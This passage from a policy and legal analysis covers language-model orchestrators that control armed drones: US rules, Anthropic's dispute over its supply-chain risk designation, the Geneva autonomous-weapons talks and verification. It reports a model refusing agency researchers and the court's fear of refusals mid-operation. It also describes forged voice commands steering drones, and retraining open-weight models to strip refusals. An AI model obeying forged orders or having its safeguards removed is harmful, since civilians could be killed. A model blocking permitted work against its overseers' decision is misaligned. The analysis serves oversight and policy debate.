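Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, were less alarmed. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the research on automation bias, used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review. He thought an update made sense because the technology was changing so fast, and he saw more continuity than change in the memorandum. But he said everything depended on the contents of the new directive, and he doubted whether people would trust this administration to carry out a policy of responsible AI.

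The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

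Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles also come from a memo rather than a binding instruction. But the 2023 directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy, and it requires monitoring after fielding. A better-worded directive would still need people to carry it out.

### The defence bill

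Congress could turn parts of the directive into law, which the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the defence policy bill for 2027. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists what they would require:

- operators able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
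- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target;
- a central collection of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records would matter most for an orchestrator. After a strike on the wrong vehicle, they could show whether the commander selected it, the model misread the order or somebody forged the order. The draft would not require a person to approve every strike, and it encourages the Pentagon to take full advantage of autonomous weapons. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, although the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

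The House bill is less demanding. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave more decisions to the Pentagon.

The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate has not passed its own. An attempt to begin debate failed on 14 July, and committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that they were still working on it in late November. There was apparently no final text by early December, so it is unknown whether the Senate's language on human judgment will survive.

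Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress has not finished by then. Expiry might delay the human-judgment rules more than weaken them. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate rules are largely based on, is in line to chair the committee that would draft the next bill.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

AI companies can add their own rules through contracts. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, as Liang reports. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, refused to drop two limits from its contract that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance.

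The first limit is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which allows an autonomous weapon once the right officials have approved it. Both might allow an orchestrator that only passes on a commander's selection of a target, but only the directive could allow the order to stop any military vehicle that ignores a warning.

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label lets the department keep a company's products out of its contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations, with opposite results so far. In August a federal court in California rejected the first, ruling that it did not meet the terms of the law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary, and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

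On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate a product. The majority decided that the law did not require malice, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable to worry that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

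Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026), an account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer that is critical of the ruling, considers a rehearing more likely than usual because of the dissent and the conflict with the California decision. While the ruling stands, the department can order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors don't have to do so until a contracting officer tells them in writing.

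OpenAI's model is reportedly restricted to translating orders, but this is less well documented, and no contract term setting that limit is public. A company that stays out of the contest, as Google now has, gets no contract in which to set limits, and a contractor could still enter with a model the company had already released to the public.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon holds that elected government, not AI suppliers, should decide which military uses are acceptable. The memorandum bases this on accountability, since voters can remove a president and the president can remove a commander, but neither voters nor soldiers choose the head of an AI company. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or change it significantly without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies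 that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless the agencies grant a temporary waiver.

There is also a good practical argument for this. A commander planning an attack has to know whether the software will work, and can't be expected to study the terms of use of every company whose model the system uses.

Anthropic replied in court that it had no malicious intent and that the Constitution protected its public statements. Suppliers can also argue that declining to sell a product for one purpose is not the same as interfering with a military operation. The government can still buy from others, and in this case it turned to other vendors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refuses to send its employees into a war zone without protection would also count as a supply-chain risk.

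The government's practical argument is strong against refusals in the middle of an attack, which are like engine failures, but much weaker against limits that suppliers set in advance. If everybody knows before a mission that a model will not select targets, commanders can plan around that, as they plan around a drone's range.

The word "lawful" is the main weakness in the Pentagon's position. Most of the detailed American rules on autonomous weapons are in the directive, and the Pentagon can rewrite it or waive the senior review it requires. The law of war still applies, but a supplier that accepts any lawful use also accepts whatever the next version of the directive permits. Vinh Nguyen, Horowitz's co-author and a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that Congress should set the limits. This would answer the Pentagon's complaint about unelected companies,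 and suppliers would know what they were agreeing to.

### Limits on a model that someone else runs

A company that runs its model in its own data centre can see how customers use it and can cut them off. It can do neither when a contractor runs an open-weight model, as with OpenAI's in the Applied Intuition bid, so OpenAI might never learn whether that model was translating an order or choosing a target.

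A licence or contract can still forbid certain uses, but the supplier must learn of a breach before it can sue, and it is unlikely to learn of one when the software runs on a classified network. The supplier could negotiate a right to inspect the system, but the Pentagon would have to let the inspectors in.

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests wherever it runs. Mondaq reports that the Washington appeals court's majority thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment. However, the contractor can retrain an open-weight model to remove the refusals.

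Trained refusals are unreliable even when nobody removes them, as Ramos Silva and Burke's trials with a malicious order showed. A model in the middle of a chain may also lack the information needed to refuse correctly. For example, the text "send drone 6 to attack target 4" doesn't show whether a commander or another program selected target 4.

The memorandum pushes the military towards the models that suppliers control least. It tells agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and an open-weight model running on the military's own computers easily meets the requirement that no company be able to switch it off.

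The contractor that assembles the system is much better placed than OpenAI to enforce a rule that the model may only translate. The contractor can add a fixed check after the model, so that an attack command reaches a drone only if its target matches one the commander selected on the screen. The Pentagon's testers could then try to get other targets past the check. The check would work with any supplier's model, but the contractor could remove it if the Pentagon asked.

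## What do international law and arms control talks say?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict (also known as international humanitarian law) applies to drones that receive orders through a language model. States have been discussing extra rules in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

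### Applying the existing rules to an order that software interprets

Most of the detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but its basic rules on attacks bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding. In 2024 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that armed forces must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that they cannot use in line with this law.

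The rule of distinction requires armed forces to attack only military targets. The protocol requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The order "keep vehicles off the bridge until dawn" identifies no military target. If the drones are allowed to fire, distinction depends on how the language model interprets "vehicles" and how the image software labels objects.

The law sets no minimum accuracy for such labels. As with fake-speech detectors, a high accuracy figure can mislead when real cases are rare. If only 10 of 200 vehicles are military and the software correctly labels 94 per cent of military vehicles and 94 per cent of civilian ones, more than half of the vehicles it labels as military will be civilian.

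Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. To judge a strike on a truck, for example, somebody has to know how much it matters to stop the truck now. The commander may know that an enemy battalion is an hour away, but the order doesn't include that. The comparison can also go out of date. A decision made at midnight doesn't account for families who start fleeing across a nearby bridge at four in the morning.

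The protocol also requires people who plan an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. These precautions arguably include checking that the order is genuine. A challenge from the code table takes about 15 seconds, so an officer who has time for one and skips it has probably not done everything feasible. The duty to cancel is hard to fulfil if nobody can contact the drone.

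Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review new weapons, and new means and methods of warfare, to check whether international law would forbid their use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers reviewing a missile can rely on tests of how it flies and explodes. For an orchestrator, they would also need tests of how it interprets vague, contradictory and misheard orders, and would have to repeat those tests after every change of language model.

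### Who answers for a misread or forged order?

Suppose the commander tells the drones to stop military trucks, the language model widens the order to all trucks, and a drone destroys an ambulance. A court would treat the people involved very differently from the state.

To convict the **commander** of a war crime, a court must usually find intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. An honest mistake is not enough. The case would be much stronger if the commander knew that the orchestrator had misread similar orders before and still used it beside a hospital. A separate doctrine, command responsibility, makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. It is hard to apply here because software cannot commit a crime.

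Similarly, an **operator** who approved the strike could be committing a crime if a red cross was clearly visible on the screen, but probably not if the screen showed a dark shape labelled "military truck" and the operator had only a few seconds to decide.

A **developer** who did not know about the attack is unlikely to be guilty of a war crime for designing the system badly. A contractor might owe damages under national law, but suing a military supplier over a wartime attack would be difficult in many countries.

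The **state** is the easiest to hold responsible, since Additional Protocol I makes it responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. It cannot avoid this by blaming the software, because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines. But it may argue that it broke no rule, because its forces took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. If that succeeds, the ambulance crew's families may have no legal claim against anybody. Supporters of new rules want to close this kind of "accountability gap", a concern that the chair of the Geneva talks described to Reuters in March 2026, in a report carried by ThePrint.

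If an enemy forges an order that sends drones to attack a school bus, the forger has deliberately directed an attack at civilians and is the person most clearly guilty of a war crime. The drones' owner could still be at fault for leaving its radio messages unsigned or its microphones open to anyone.

Whether the attack also counts as an act of the state that owns the drone may depend on who or what carried it out. If a deceived soldier fires, the state is answerable because a member of its armed forces acted, even though an enemy caused it. If the enemy takes over the control link and flies the drone itself, the attack is much more naturally treated as the enemy's act. A language model that obeys a forged order falls between these cases, because the state's own system carried out the order but none of its soldiers decided anything. The law on this case appears to be unsettled.

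### Is it lawful to imitate an enemy commander?

International law often allows an army to deceive its enemy with forged orders. Additional Protocol I lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. But it forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means abusing the enemy's trust in the protection that the law of war provides. For example, an attacker who pretends to surrender and then opens fire commits perfidy, because the law obliges the other side to spare people who surrender.

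So whether a cloned voice is lawful depends on what it makes the enemy believe. Suppose an attacker copies the captain's voice and orders the drones to leave the bridge and search a village, so that the attacker's tanks can cross. This is a lawful ruse, much like the false directions British speakers gave to German pilots in Operation Corona, because nobody has a legal right to assume that a voice on the radio is their own captain's. The protocol also restricts the use of enemy uniforms, flags and emblems, but a voice does not naturally fit any of these.

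Now suppose the captain's cloned voice says that the next three trucks carry wounded soldiers and must pass. The trucks actually carry armed troops, who drive up to the guards and shoot them. Using the same cloned voice was lawful in the other case, but here it is perfidy because the attackers used the protection of the wounded to kill.

A ruse is lawful only if it also breaks no other rule of war. Tricking an enemy's drones into attacking the enemy's own tanks would generally be allowed, but tricking them into attacking a school bus would not.

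The drafters of the 1977 rule on perfidy had no reason to consider automated command. Perfidy involves inviting an adversary's confidence, and software has no confidence to betray. If a false message that trucks are carrying wounded goes straight to a language model, which lets them through, a defence lawyer could argue that no person was deceived. The better answer is probably that the commander was deceived, because the commander set up the system to spare the wounded and relied on the enemy not to abuse that. Otherwise an army that automates its protection of ambulances would lose the legal protection against fake ones.

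### The talks in Geneva

The main forum for new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its separate protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a new protocol could cover autonomous weapons. Decisions require consensus, so a single party can block a proposal. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, the experts usually agree on some language late on the final night of talks and drop other provisions they had discussed at length.

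In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. One of them advises states developing or acquiring these weapons to consider physical security and safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. This is the closest the talks have come to addressing forged commands. But the principles are not binding, and a state could follow this one by considering the risk of unauthenticated voice commands without doing anything to reduce it.

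The expert group then spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on the possible contents of an instrument. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should achieve this by, among other things:

- keeping the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
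- limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

The last measure in the list would let a state choose a self-destruct timer instead of a stop order that works under jamming. A timer would eventually end a mistaken mission, but not in time to help the people on the bus.

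The restriction on mission parameters would leave out much of what a language model does. It seems to assume that a person has set the parameters and that the danger is the system changing them later. But when a commander says "until dawn" and the model enters 6.40, the model is setting a parameter, not changing one that a person set. The instrument could cover this by requiring a person to confirm the values that the model fills in.

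The draft called for "understandable" command interfaces and measures against automation bias. It did not mention authentication, hacking or spoofing. An orchestrator could therefore have an understandable interface and still accept orders from an impostor. A careful state might discover this weakness through its duties to test weapons and train their users, but the draft did not specifically require anyone to look for it.

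The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, praised the next draft, from July 2026, as a strong basis for negotiations. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out a requirement that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Explainability would be difficult to achieve with language models. A model can write a plausible reason for choosing a truck as a target, but that reason is also generated text and may not describe how the model made the choice.

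The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, made further changes in the final week to get everyone's agreement. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that session, he deleted a paragraph. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" could have weakened existing duties. Austria, which regretted the deletion, said the paragraph had covered manufacturing among other subjects. The chair also clarified the passage on explainability, because some delegations did not regard its terms as agreed law.

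The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the summary by In den Bosch includes control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. He did not mention security against forged commands, though the measures to reduce risk could include it. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the result a solid basis for a treaty.

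Türkiye interpreted the same text much more narrowly. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control. In Türkiye's view, the text also allows autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. On that reading, a commander could authorise the bridge mission at midnight and leave the drones to choose their own targets until morning.

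### A person gives every order, but software fills in its meaning

Rules like these would clearly cover some systems that include an orchestrator, because the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon is fairly broad. The December draft described it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. A language model, an orchestrator and a group of armed drones could together meet that description, even if no single drone did.

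Just before the report was adopted, In den Bosch stated for the record how the group understood its final definition. He said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," not the purpose it was designed for. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation that the attack's planners have identified, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The definition covers a system that chooses within a class, even when a person has named the class.

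The order to stop any military vehicle that ignores a warning therefore falls under the definition if stopping includes firing, because the commander's sentence does not count as selecting the target. A vague order also falls under it when the model turns the order into a class of targets and the drones attack members of that class without further human approval.

The chair's interpretation, which is based on what a system can do, goes further than the US directive, whose exemption depends on whether a system has a mode *intended* for autonomous action. The chair's interpretation seems to cover any orchestrator that can let drones attack by themselves, even if commanders always choose to approve each strike. Governments may resist this, since a software update could give many remotely operated drones the same ability.

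If the software cannot fire without approval, the system is probably outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. But the software may have identified the truck, hidden the other three vehicles and left the commander 40 seconds to decide. An instrument limited to autonomous weapons would not cover such a system, so its measures against automation bias would not apply. Unarmed drones are also outside the definition, as they are under the US directive. People who act on what the software shows them still have the ordinary duties of distinction and precaution.

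The ICRC wants two additions that would limit what an autonomous weapon could do with a vague order. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers. The bus can be a lawful target while they are aboard, but it may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon strikes.

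Under this restriction, the drones at the bridge could attack a tank but not a farmer's pickup that might be carrying fighters. Software is well suited to enforcing it, because a fixed rule could reject any target outside a short list of types, however the model interpreted "vehicles". The rule would still depend on the cameras distinguishing a tank from a tractor in the dark. The ICRC reports that earlier drafts contained the restriction but that it was removed before July.

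### The November conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. It gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group should recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained that some delegations had objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

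Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a similar count from the middle of the conference. Austria had argued in September that states needed a protocol separating acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones. It also warned that another mandate only for discussion would not settle the remaining disagreements.

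Russia told the same September meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It considered human control important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harmful effects of war. If Russia is right, a ban could lead to more deaths. But the claim depends on how well a particular weapon recognises civilians, and a state that chooses its own form of control need not show anyone evidence of this.

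The United States also argues that existing law is sufficient. At the conference it was reluctant to accept a binding treaty, though it said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control that week. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting, reports without quoting any diplomat by name that participants accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. Israel also opposed the treaty proposal, according to Khaama Press.

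The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the new mandate "watered-down". It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest. Shortly before the meeting, Human Rights Watch had asked for one year of treaty negotiations in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

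Support is broader at the UN General Assembly. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which 163 states called for the negotiation of an instrument, according to an ICRC statement reported by Anews. The previous year's resolution called only for finishing the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

The resolution does not stop a single state from blocking an agreement in Geneva, where the CCW decides by consensus. The CCW has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the 163 states have no say in its decisions. Supporters could negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly or outside the UN, as states did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. This would avoid the consensus rule, but the treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. It could still affect what their allies buy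 and what companies in the member states may sell.

### How could anyone check?

A treaty inspector can count missiles or see that a stockpile of mines is gone, but a drone that needs approval for every attack can look exactly like one that does not. The difference might be one setting in the orchestrator, which the owner could change an hour after the inspector left.

The chair's emphasis on capability makes this harder. Inspectors could give an orchestrator orders in a simulator and see whether it attacks without approval. But even a thousand tests without an unapproved attack would not prove that it can't make one. Inspectors would learn more from the source code, but states guard it closely. Türkiye said in September that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

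The December draft did not provide for inspections. It encouraged states to share their weapons-review practices and required them to have their own mechanisms for investigating possible violations. These measures could improve the conduct of a state that wants to comply, but other states would have to take its word for the results.

Evidence from the battlefield would help only a little in showing whether a person chose a drone's targets. A drone that keeps finding new targets while the enemy is jamming its link is probably choosing them itself, but it might also be working through a list that a person approved before launch. Outsiders could more easily check limits on area and time, because they can see where and when a drone attacks.

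Sealed logs are a more promising method. After each mission, an army could calculate a hash of the orchestrator's log and deposit it with a neutral body. The hash would reveal nothing about the mission, but investigators who later obtained the log could use the hash to check whether the log had been changed. This would not catch an army that kept some missions out of the logs or recorded false approvals from the start.

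Such logs would also matter when a state claims that an order was forged. If a government's drones hit a school bus, it could say that an enemy had cloned a commander's voice, and outsiders would have little way to test the claim. The recording, the transcript and the signatures on the commands might settle the question, but the government under suspicion would hold all of them.
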